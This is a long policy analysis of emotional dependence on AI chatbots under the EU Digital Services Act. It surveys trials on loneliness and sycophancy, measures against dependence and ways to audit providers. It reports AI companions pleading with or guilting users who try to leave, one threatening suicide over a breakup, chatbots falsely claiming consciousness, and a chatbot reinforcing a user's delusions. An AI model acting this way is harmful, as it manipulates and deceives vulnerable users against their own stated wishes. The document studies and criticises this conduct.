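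A possible explanation comes from a shorter experiment with 592 people in the same paper. After a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot, participants expected it to take more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem. They also felt less need to talk about it again. When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them best. The same preference probably contributed to OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update.

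Companion apps provide the clearest example of a design that keeps people talking against their wishes. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and classified the app's reply by hand.

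| App | Replies to goodbyes classed as manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average across the first five apps was 37.4%. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some appealed to guilt or curiosity, and some implied that the user needed the character's permission to go. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, so a companion chatbot can evidently work without them. The percentages come from new conversations with a simulated user, and nobody knows how often the apps reply this way to someone who has talked to the same character for months.

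De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.2 in the polite group. People who read a guilt-inducing plea not to leave stayed for 42 seconds.

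People kept chatting because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves, and many were polite to a chatbot that was trying to stop them leaving. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply and found that about three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to go. A provider would be wrong to count those extra messages as a sign of satisfaction.

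The experiment doesn't show that such replies cause dependence, because an extra minute or so is a small effect and nobody followed the participants afterwards. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. Some users may leave for good, while others, perhaps the loneliest, may come to believe that leaving is unkind.

### Who benefits, and for how long

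Some of the evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from the same research group. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), the researchers assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by nearly the same amount among those who talked to the chatbot (from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale) and those who talked to a person (from 38.4 to 31.3). Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier.

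The groups were small, with 54 people talking to a chatbot and 46 to a human. The researchers had excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but the results were similar when they put those people back in. Those 46 people each talked to a stranger who happened to be online, so a chatbot that does as well for 15 minutes may still be a poor substitute for a close relative.

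In a second, week-long experiment, one group talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes each day, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. The 314 people who completed all seven chatbot sessions were less lonely after each one, with scores falling from 36.6 to 30.7 on average. After their sessions, they were also less lonely than the control group overall, though the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), which could have made the benefit look larger if those who left disliked the chatbot.

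Most of this relief seems to have worn off by the next day. Loneliness declined by only about a point a day over the week, much less than if each fall of about six points had lasted, and it declined in the control group too. Temporary relief is still worth something to a lonely person, but it could also give them a reason to come back every evening. The study did not follow participants after day seven.

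Longer trials have been less encouraging. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Word games are a better comparison than doing nothing because they also give people a daily activity. The review also covers a trial in which texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a highly supportive chatbot did.

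Older people who live alone may benefit more. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* includes a two-month study of 60 such people, half of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved in the robot group relative to the others. Participants said the robot gave them company and helped restore a daily routine. The result may not carry over to an app, which is quite different from a robot that sits in the room and reminds someone to take a walk. The benefit may also not last. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* cites a study of another robot, Hyodol, in which depressive symptoms improved after three months but the improvement was gone at six.

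Chatbots built to deliver a specific therapy have a stronger record than companion chatbots. According to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a scoping review, researchers have run more randomised trials of therapy chatbots, and symptoms improved in the short term in several of them. A company can't use those trials to defend a companion chatbot, because a companion has no treatment plan and no point at which the user is supposed to finish.

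The evidence so far suggests that the loneliest people benefit less from companion chatbots than others do. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. The study was observational, so those people might have been doing badly anyway. In HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026), a Finnish-based team that combined social media data with users' own accounts describes both comfort and deepening distress. One of the researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, says that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us".

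The benefits and harms can coexist. A conversation with a chatbot can make someone feel better that evening, even if repeated use leaves them with fewer friends. To test this, researchers would have to control who uses a companion chatbot for many months, and few volunteers would let someone else make that choice for so long.

### Why the evidence is still weak

None of these trials could have detected a severe but rare harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment, which would be about three of the 2,028 participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial. If all three had lost two standard deviations of well-being, a disastrous decline for each, the average would have fallen by 0.003 SD, well within the trial's margin of error of about 0.05 SD. A company can therefore truthfully cite a large trial that found no average harm even if its product seriously harms thousands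 of users.

The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes displacement and use resembling dependence as documented in some groups, but reports that nobody has measured them as causal effects across a population.

The way researchers recruit people skews their samples in both directions. Trials of the general public include few people who are already dependent, while studies of companion users often include almost nobody else. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), for example, recruited from Reddit communities devoted to AI companionship. The paper acknowledges that these people are unusually invested in the systems and that their accounts can't show whether companions help or harm over time. Studies that follow users for a year also lose many of them (63% in Zhang and colleagues' study), and those who leave may be the ones who recovered or the ones who got worse.

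Nearly all the outcomes are also self-reported. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks after the ban ended, people in the two-week group reported much less AI use than the control group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' usage did not differ significantly. People may have misjudged their own behaviour or said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear, and the same could be true of their answers about loneliness.

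Researchers don't agree on what to measure either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes emotional dependence as involving craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception. Kirk and colleagues relied mainly on how sad people felt when conversations ended. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* drew items from existing scales, including "I rely too much on AI chatbots", which comes close to describing dependence, and a statement about wanting to use chatbots in one's own job, which people could agree with without being dependent. Scores on these different scales aren't readily comparable, so reviewers can't easily combine the studies. Folk and Dunn's results show that even two measures of loneliness can give different results in the same group of people.

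By the time researchers publish, the product has usually changed. The 15-minute experiment on loneliness used a GPT-3 model in April 2023, and the week-long one used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Kirk and colleagues used a model much smaller than the leading ones of the time. Newer chatbots talk more fluently and remember more, which could strengthen the comfort and the attachment. A new model can also remove a problem, but trials of an old version can't show whether it did. Results about general mechanisms, such as the effect of agreement, should stay relevant longer than results about a particular app.

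### How this compares with research on social media

Research on social media is several years ahead of research on chatbots. In 2020, economists led by Hunt Allcott published a trial that paid people to leave Facebook, and a later trial covered both Facebook and Instagram. Zhao and colleagues summarise these trials as suggesting that giving up social media can increase offline social activity and improve well-being. Their own chatbot trial, published in November 2026, uses the same design, including a control group that abstains only briefly. One trial is not enough to establish whether giving up chatbots has similar effects, and researchers should run the next one with users of companion chatbots.

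Earlier research on internet use is a reason for patience. In 1998, Robert Kraut, now one of Zhao's co-authors, and his colleagues reported that new internet users became less socially involved and lonelier. When they followed up many of the same people a few years later, the harm had largely disappeared. By then the internet had changed, and more of the users' friends and relatives were online. Some early effects of chatbots could fade too, although a chatbot doesn't become a better way to reach friends as more people use it.

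Outside researchers can change how warm a chatbot is or how much it agrees with users and then measure the effect, whereas they can't rebuild TikTok's recommender system and assign people to different versions. The evidence on those two chatbot features is therefore already fairly good, though the evidence on long-term harm is poor. A provider assessing its risks under the DSA can hardly call the effect of warm replies on attachment unforeseeable. Its own records would be much more informative than anything published so far about how often that attachment becomes harmful.

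| Claim | Best evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier users are lonelier and more dependent on average | Fang and colleagues; Phang and colleagues | High for the correlation, low that use is the main cause |
| Ordinary ChatGPT use makes people slightly lonelier | Zhao and colleagues: two weeks without AI, 625 people | Moderate; a single trial |
| Companion use lowers well-being over a year | Zhang and colleagues; Folk and Dunn | Low; observational, with tiny or inconsistent links |
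| Warm, relationship-seeking replies increase attachment | Kirk and colleagues: four weeks, 2,028 people | High over a month, unknown beyond it |
| Agreeable replies make human company less satisfying | Ibrahim and colleagues: three weeks, 1,364 people | Low to moderate; an exploratory measure |
| Manipulative replies to goodbyes prolong conversations | De Freitas and colleagues: 1,161 people | High for the extra minute, unknown for dependence |
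| A conversation with a chatbot relieves loneliness that day | *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*: up to seven days | Moderate to high |
| Regular use reduces loneliness for months | Small robot studies with older people; no effect in the 21-day trial | Low |
| Chatbots cause severe dependence in a small share of users | Reports from subgroups and OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment | Plausible, but nobody has measured how often |

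## Choosing design changes that reduce dependence

Measures under Article 35 must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", suit the specific risk and take account of fundamental rights. According to the preamble's explanation of this test, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 86*, measures should be proportionate to what the provider can afford and avoid "unnecessary restrictions" on the use of the service. The provider should also give particular consideration to freedom of expression.

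A measure against dependence is effective if fewer people become dependent, or if dependent users find it easier to cut back. Launching a feature or counting how many people switch it on does not show either result. In July 2026, the European Board for Digital Services warned that providers may adopt a measure because it is cheap or easy, and gave screen-time tools as an example of a measure that may not work even though a provider lists it. The Board has not yet identified any measure as "best" or even "good" practice, so OpenAI has no approved list to follow.

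Whether a design change is proportionate depends on what users who aren't dependent would lose. If 0.15% of users are dependent, the other 99.85% may gain little from a restriction. A provider therefore needs little evidence to justify a change that hardly anyone would notice, but much more to justify removing something people value.

### What carries over from TikTok

The Commission's February 2026 demands of TikTok are the obvious starting point, but they fit a chatbot unevenly.

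| Demand of TikTok | Closest change to a chatbot | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Disable infinite scroll over time | Stop ending personal replies with a question or an offer | There is no scroll to disable, and the user already has to write the next message |
| Add effective breaks, including at night | Pause long or late personal conversations | The pause may interrupt someone in distress |
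| Adapt the recommender system | Keep conversation length and return visits out of the training rewards | Users' ratings can reward the same behaviour indirectly |

In its November findings on rabbit holes, the Commission also wanted TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, as Chan reported. This makes sense for a feed, because what people say they want is probably a better guide to their interests than what they linger on. Stated preferences may be less reliable for chatbots. Lena, the invented user who fell out of touch with her sister, would sincerely have said she wanted a chatbot that took her side.

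Warmth is also part of what users value in a chatbot, so a provider that reduces it changes the product. The Commission could ask providers to remove behaviors that few users would miss, such as pleading with users who try to leave, but it could not treat warmth as another addictive feature to turn off.

### Breaks, reminders and notifications

A break prompt interrupts a habit so the user can decide whether to continue. OpenAI added "gentle reminders" to ChatGPT for long sessions in 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported that teenagers would get more of them. OpenAI's announcements include no figures on whether people who see the reminders end their sessions or come back less often. The reminders resemble the TikTok tools that the European Commission provisionally found ineffective because users could easily dismiss them.

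Session length may also be the wrong trigger for prompts. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* suggests that how often young adults turn to a chatbot, and how their behaviour changes over time, are more useful signs of dependence. Lena's hour in the evening might never trigger a prompt, while a programmer at work would see several a day and learn to ignore them.

A limit that users choose in advance looks more promising. ChatGPT already lets parents with linked accounts set "Quiet Hours" for teenagers. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, teenagers without a linked parent have to set the hours themselves. A similar setting for adults would let Lena choose a bedtime at noon, when stopping is easy, but it would have to be somewhat harder to cancel at midnight.

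Reminders that the user is talking to a machine rest on a different idea, that people will feel less close to a chatbot if they remember it has no feelings. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that the evidence doesn't support this. People in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment. It could also make an isolated person feel even more alone and, the researchers fear, contribute to suicidal thoughts in extreme cases.

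Researchers disagree about when chatbots should remind users that they are not human. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders could do the most harm when a lonely user is looking for support, which often happens in those same conversations. Their opinion paper draws on related research, and they call for studies of when reminders help. A large provider could test this by randomly varying when reminders appear, with safeguards for people in crisis.

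Until someone does, the safer way to be honest is for the chatbot to answer truthfully whenever a user asks what it is, as Frei and Sparzynski also recommend, and never to claim feelings. A disclaimer banner achieves little if the chatbot contradicts it. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* reports that companions routinely claimed to be real and conscious despite disclaimers.

Cutting notifications is simpler. A message that looks personal can bring back someone who was trying to stay away, so the provider could turn such messages off by default and stop sending them to people who have stopped using the chatbot. The evidence comes mostly from other products. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes dating services that drew people back with teasers such as "someone likes you". Match Group, one company that did this, is now under a permanent US Federal Trade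 Commission order restricting deceptive advertising.

Limiting notifications would probably reach too few people. Lena opened the chatbot every evening without being prompted. But users would lose almost nothing by getting fewer notifications, and anyone who wants a reminder to take a pill could still ask for one, so the measure seems proportionate even if the evidence for it is weak.

### Letting people leave

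The evidence is better for a rule against pressuring users who say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues showed experimentally that such pressure keeps people talking when they want to leave, and one of the six apps they examined operated without it. The rule would also apply most often in long, highly engaged conversations. Users of the well-being app Flourish typed a farewell in only 11.5% of conversations, but the rate rose with conversation length and passed 50% in highly engaged exchanges.

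Companies might lose little by complying. In the last experiment, needy or coercive goodbyes hurt the company most, partly by making more people intend to quit and more people think it could be legally liable.

A provider could easily choose the wrong replies to remove, though. When the character grabbed the user's arm, 32.6% of those who kept writing reacted negatively. When it said it had one more thing to tell them, only 4.1% did, yet this tactic kept people in the conversation longest. A company that relied on complaints would remove the grabbing and keep the more effective tactic. A stricter rule would require the chatbot to answer a farewell with a goodbye and introduce nothing new, which would be easy to test.

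Even that rule would miss Lena's case. When she typed that she ought to sleep, the chatbot replied that the evenings were its favourite part of the day. She hadn't said goodbye, so the rule must also cover hints that a user wants to stop, and attempts to end the relationship. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Some companions begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is far too small to show how common this is, and the researchers approached some people because they had posted about their experiences. But no plausible benefit to users would justify keeping such replies as a default.

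### Romance, warmth and memory

OpenAI has restricted ChatGPT's persona most for teenagers. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The aim is to make the chatbot seem less like a partner. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the general idea, since warmer versions of a chatbot made people more attached. But moderate warmth had the strongest effect, so a provider could ban every term of endearment and still leave the chatbot with the level of warmth that increases attachment most.

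Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* raised a similar doubt at the launch. OpenAI lets teenagers customise ChatGPT's voice, and a warm voice may affect them emotionally even if the model says it has no feelings. The group tested the product before and after launch and rated it an unacceptable risk because it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). That rating covers the whole product, so it doesn't show whether the new persona makes teenagers less dependent. OpenAI's announcement reports no measured effect on dependence either.

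Character.AI took a blunter approach, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Such a ban removes the risk on one app for teenagers the age checks catch, but some teenagers will lie about their age or move to a less careful competitor. Frei and Sparzynski would use blanket bans and strict age limits only as a last resort because these measures also take away all the benefits.

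Limiting memory is harder to justify, because memory made little difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial. Forgetting is meant to stop a chatbot from building up the shared history that makes it difficult to leave, but it can have the opposite effect. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, kept reminding a character that continued to forget. The paper describes this as emotional labour, because the user had to keep the relationship going for both sides.

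Users can also be hurt when a chatbot forgets. Nguyen and colleagues quote a user whose chatbot asked their name just after they had confided that their wife was cheating on them. Letting users see and delete what the chatbot remembers would protect their privacy and make a fresh start easier. A mandatory limit on memory would harm all users for a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

### Referral to other people

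If part of the harm comes from losing contact with people, a chatbot could encourage users to restore that contact. Zhang and colleagues found a tiny link between companion use, less time with people in person and lower well-being, and it remained when they looked only at the 331 people still using chatbots at the follow-up.

OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to encourage real-world connection when a conversation suggests emotional reliance. In its published example, a user prefers talking to AI over people, and ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to what people give, "not replace them". The reply is kind and sensible, but it also tells the user that ChatGPT is available at any time and ends by asking why these conversations feel easier, which gives a lonely person a reason to continue the conversation. To learn whether such replies work, OpenAI would have to find out whether users then contacted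 anyone.

Some users have nobody to contact. One participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". General advice to see friends could make that person feel worse. For Lena, a specific suggestion to ring her sister back would be much more useful. The chatbot could make that suggestion only because it remembered her sister, which is another reason to be careful about restricting memory.

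A more forceful referral brings in another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver. The contact must accept within a week, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT*. If the system detects a possible serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small team of trained reviewers assesses the case before any notification goes out. The contact learns the general reason for concern but receives no transcript.

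Consent, human review and limited disclosure make this feature about as respectful as one of its kind can be. But it covers self-harm, not dependence, and helps only people who set it up beforehand. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, warned that the setup may be difficult for someone in crisis.

### Changing the training objective

The measures so far leave the model's general behaviour much as it was. Changing the training objective means rewarding different replies, for instance by giving less weight to users' approval and more to whether the model questions a one-sided story. This comes closest to addressing the likely cause of dependence. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* identifies agreeableness as central to sustaining addictive reliance, particularly when users have formed intimate relationships with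 chatbots.

It is also the safeguard for which OpenAI has published the most figures. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80% in real use, compared with the August version. In a separate test on difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. These figures have different baselines and judges, so they can't be compared directly, but both suggest that the model's replies changed considerably.

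Neither percentage shows that fewer people became dependent. A user could get better replies and still come back every night. The improvement may also be smallest for the most dependent users. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed safeguards in long conversations among the things the company needed to improve. OpenAI later reported more than 95% reliability in a test of long conversations, but that test was about self-harm and suicide.

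A provider might also overcorrect and produce a cold model, which users then abandon for a warmer competitor. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the agreeable and challenging chatbots had the same instructions on tone, which suggests that a model can disagree without becoming unfriendly. Providers should therefore reduce agreement before warmth. There is some evidence that excessive agreement does harm, and users lose less when a chatbot stops flattering them than when it stops being friendly.

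### Finding dependent users

A provider could avoid burdening everyone else by detecting dependent users and intervening only with them. Detecting them is difficult because they are rare.

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 90% of dependent users, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 99% of the others alone. Suppose also that 0.15% of users are dependent, which treats OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment as if it measured dependence. Among a million users, the detector would give these results:

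| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not dependent | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flagged users who are really dependent is:

1,350 ÷ 11,335 ≈ 12%

So about 88% of the people the detector flags are not dependent, even though both of its accuracy figures are high. It wrongly flags only one in a hundred non-dependent users, but there are 666 of them for every dependent user. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a figure of more than 900 million weekly users worldwide. At that scale, the detector would correctly flag about 1.2 million people and wrongly flag about 9 million.

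The errors could also accumulate. If the provider ran the detector every week and each week's mistakes were independent, about 41% of non-dependent users would be falsely flagged at least once in a year. The real figure would probably be lower because the detector would tend to flag the same people again. Someone who writes about a bereavement for months, for example, could face the intervention repeatedly.

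For half of the people it flags to be dependent, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.86%. Adding a second check would help more if it used different evidence. If the second check were as accurate as the first and their errors were unrelated, about 92% of the people flagged by both would be dependent, but the two checks together would miss 285 of the 1,500 dependent users. Asking the user a few questions might provide different evidence. Rereading the same conversations with another model would not, because a sad but healthy user would probably look dependent to both models.

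Whether 12% is good enough depends on what is done to the people flagged. If the chatbot becomes a little less agreeable or mentions a friend, those flagged by mistake lose almost nothing. OpenAI's practice of sending some sensitive conversations to safer models is also fairly mild. Locking an account, telling a relative or having an employee read private chats would be disproportionate when seven or eight of every nine people affected are not dependent. Using trained reviewers, as OpenAI does, makes more sense for possible suicide, where a missed case could be fatal and users have chosen to enrol.

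OpenAI has also worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but says this work currently covers self-harm and harm to others. Extending it to dependence would mean keeping a record of people's emotional lives, which would itself be a serious intrusion.

A provider can avoid much of the problem by looking for harmful replies instead of dependent users. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which had encouraged his delusions for nearly a month. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. Delusions are a different harm from dependence, but the same method should work for both. If a tool wrongly flags a reply as discouraging someone from seeing friends, the chatbot only has to write another one, and nobody has to decide whether the user is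 ill.

### When a companion changes overnight

An intervention can also harm the people it is meant to protect. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported grief-like reactions when Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023. Replika restored the feature for existing users within about two months. OpenAI had a similar experience when it withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. It soon restored the model, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

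*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises one such case from Reddit. An isolated user had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a single companion over more than a year. An update then made it colder and more distant. The user knew that it wasn't human but felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it. A provider that measured only whether dependence ended would count this case as a success and miss the user's distress.

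Smaller changes can hurt too, because a safety update can look to the user like a partner losing interest. One participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study had a companion that once sent flowers and poems, and complained to it that "you don't do those things anymore".

Strong grief may be a sign of how dependent some users had become, so these reactions don't prove that the companies were wrong to change their products. But a proportionate measure has to account for harm during the transition, which a provider can do a lot to reduce. It could announce the change well in advance, make it gradually, and let people save their conversations. To keep users from blaming themselves, it could also explain that the company changed the software.

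The provider could also apply the new design to new accounts first, since those users have not yet formed an attachment to the chatbot. It should randomise among the new accounts to measure the effect, because new and existing users differ in many other ways and comparing them would be misleading. But people who are already dependent would wait longest for help, and a provider shouldn't be able to use the attachment it created as a permanent excuse for not changing the product. Where the existing design is dangerous, for example because the chatbot threatens suicide when users leave, the provider should change it at once.

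### Adults who want a companion

The preamble's warnings about unnecessary restrictions and freedom of expression give adults a serious objection to many of these measures. An adult may want a romantic companion chatbot, know exactly what it is, and prefer it to the alternatives. Frei and Sparzynski list real benefits, including comfort, practice and a perceived safe space for exploring fantasies. The law doesn't usually require people to justify how they spend their free time, even when others consider it a waste.

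Frequent use is a poor reason to override that choice. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that word games had proved more habit-forming than an AI companion four weeks after the end of the trial that compared them, yet nobody proposes making such games less enjoyable for that reason.

The objection is much weaker against some measures than others. A chatbot's plea to stay works against what the user has just said they want, so removing it usually increases their freedom. There are exceptions, since someone writing a melodrama may want a character who begs. Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to care for a relationship. The term applies when the pattern serves the product at the user's expense, so it is a poor fit for a scene the user asked for.

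A default can protect people without forbidding anything. Chen and Hiniker describe how the dating app Bumble automatically blurs nude images in private chats and lets the recipient decide whether to view them. A chatbot could likewise start with romance, pleas to stay and unprompted messages turned off, and let adults quickly turn them on in the settings. People would then not end up with a clingy companion by accident.

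Defaults have two weaknesses. First, the people most at risk are probably the most likely to change them, perhaps late at night. A short delay before the change takes effect would help, as would having the chatbot regularly ask, in neutral terms, whether the user still wants it. Second, the company has a reason to make the change tempting. Offering to "unlock" a closer relationship during an emotional conversation would undermine the default's protection.

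Some design choices can't be left to user settings. OpenAI has to choose how readily its model agrees with people, and that choice will influence users who never open the settings. Respecting autonomy here means telling users when they may be wrong and leaving the decision to them. Lena could still decide not to ring her sister, but the model would have told her at least once that her sister might have a point.

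## Auditing a chatbot and giving researchers data

The risk assessment and mitigation measures are the provider's own account of its service. The DSA lets outsiders check that account mainly through a yearly audit under Article 37 and data access for researchers under Article 40. Both are harder to use for a chatbot than for a social network because most of the evidence is in private conversations.

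### The yearly audit

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules for audits. One firm can do the whole audit, or several can share it and hire specialists. Each firm must be independent of the provider, but the necessary expertise can be spread among them. This suits a chatbot audit, since accountants could check the documents while engineers test the model and clinical psychologists assess the conversations.

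However, the independence rules may exclude some of the best candidates. An auditor must not have recently sold the provider related services, and under the preamble even one-off compliance tests count as such services. If OpenAI paid a specialist lab last spring to test whether its safeguards for lonely users comply with the DSA, that lab probably couldn't audit ChatGPT this year.

The auditor must reach "reasonable" assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. For each obligation, it reaches a conclusion on the provider's compliance that is positive, positive with comments or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If it can't reach a conclusion, it must explain why. The provider then publishes its response to any recommendations in an audit implementation report.

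As written, these rules require the auditor to do much more than check documents. The auditor must judge whether the provider rated the probability and severity of each risk appropriately, and compare the risk before and after each mitigation measure. For chat functions based on large language models, the preamble suggests combining methods such as log analysis and tests in simulated environments.

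Auditors have to test the algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts" or consider tests necessary. Under the rules, reports by the European Board for Digital Services can raise such doubts, and the Board's July 2026 report mentions concerns about chatbots and minors' mental well-being. OpenAI's auditor would therefore struggle to justify relying on documents alone, at least where minors are concerned.

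### What auditors have said so far

Auditors have said very little about addictive design, and least about the platforms that the Commission has accused of it. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that in the first round of audits, auditors gave no conclusion on the main risk duties of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress. The Commission was investigating all four, and an industry group of audit firms had advised its members to withhold conclusions in such cases because the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

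Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, sees no legal basis for these gaps and argues that an investigation makes an audit more important. If the Commission opened a case over dependence on ChatGPT, OpenAI's auditor might leave similar gaps in its audits, possibly for years if the case were appealed.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted the auditors' conclusions for 23 services in the second round. KPMG is a DSA auditor, so it has an interest in how the system looks. Only 5% of conclusions on the duty to assess risks were negative, and 9% of those on the duty to mitigate them, compared with 43% on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about content those people reported. One platform received a negative conclusion partly because of its infinite scroll, but that was under Article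 25, which doesn't apply to search engines such as ChatGPT.

Auditors were quite willing to fail a client when the law gave them something definite to check. Their leniency on Articles 34 and 35 is therefore probably due more to the lack of benchmarks than to the fees their clients pay them, which critics blame.

Holznagel's examples show auditors limiting their work when they lack benchmarks. For its Facebook audit, EY agreed with Meta not to interpret the law. It used the DSA's own wording as its criteria, along with any definitions Meta had. In its YouTube audit, EY stated that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. An audit of ChatGPT with the same limits would leave out most of what could cause dependence.

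The fees still matter because a platform can replace an auditor that criticizes it. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions on both its risk assessment and its mitigation. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions on duties under investigation. But a critical auditor doesn't always lose the client. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

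Scott and Jahangir also found that Google added signs of unhealthy relationships with chatbots to the risks it considers in its 2026 reports. Auditors may use other providers' published assessments as evidence, so if OpenAI left this risk out, its auditor could ask why Google had included it.

### A dependence audit, step by step

An audit of emotional dependence could go wrong before testing begins, because the rules direct auditors to base their criteria on the provider's own benchmarks. If OpenAI's benchmark were that fewer than 1% of users spend over four hours a day on ChatGPT, it could meet that target with thousands of users like Lena, who spent an hour each evening with ChatGPT instead of with her sister. The auditor should decide in advance what would count as a failure, such as a rise in users' failed attempts to quit that the provider ignored. Holznagel argues that the real standard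 is the DSA, so a provider shouldn't receive a positive conclusion just for meeting a benchmark that overlooks dependence.

**Training objectives and product metrics.** The auditor would ask for the reward signals and their weights, the instructions to human raters, the metrics each product team is supposed to improve, and the conditions for launching a model. It should also follow a few real decisions from start to finish, because practice can fall well short of written policy. An auditor following the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have seen users' approval outweigh expert testers' doubts. A policy against emotional over-reliance will have little effect if the people approving a launch see only ratings and retention.

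Large providers routinely give different versions of a product to different groups of users. The auditor needs the complete list of these experiments, including any that ended early, and should choose which to examine. Otherwise a company could present five trials in which break reminders worked and omit fifteen in which they didn't. The most useful experiments are those that withheld a safeguard from a randomly chosen group, because a before-and-after comparison could confuse the safeguard's effect with that of a new model or the time of year. The auditor should also reanalyse the results for the heaviest users, because an average across all users can hide the effects on them.

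**Simulated users.** A second language model plays a person with a fixed history and talks to the chatbot over many simulated evenings, with memory switched on. De Freitas and colleagues used only four exchanges before their simulated user said goodbye, far too few for this purpose. One simulated user could follow Lena's path from work emails to homesickness, quarrels and an attempt to stop. Others could include a bereaved person with plenty of friends and a novelist who wants a clingy character. These would help the audit also detect a chatbot that has become cold or suspicious.

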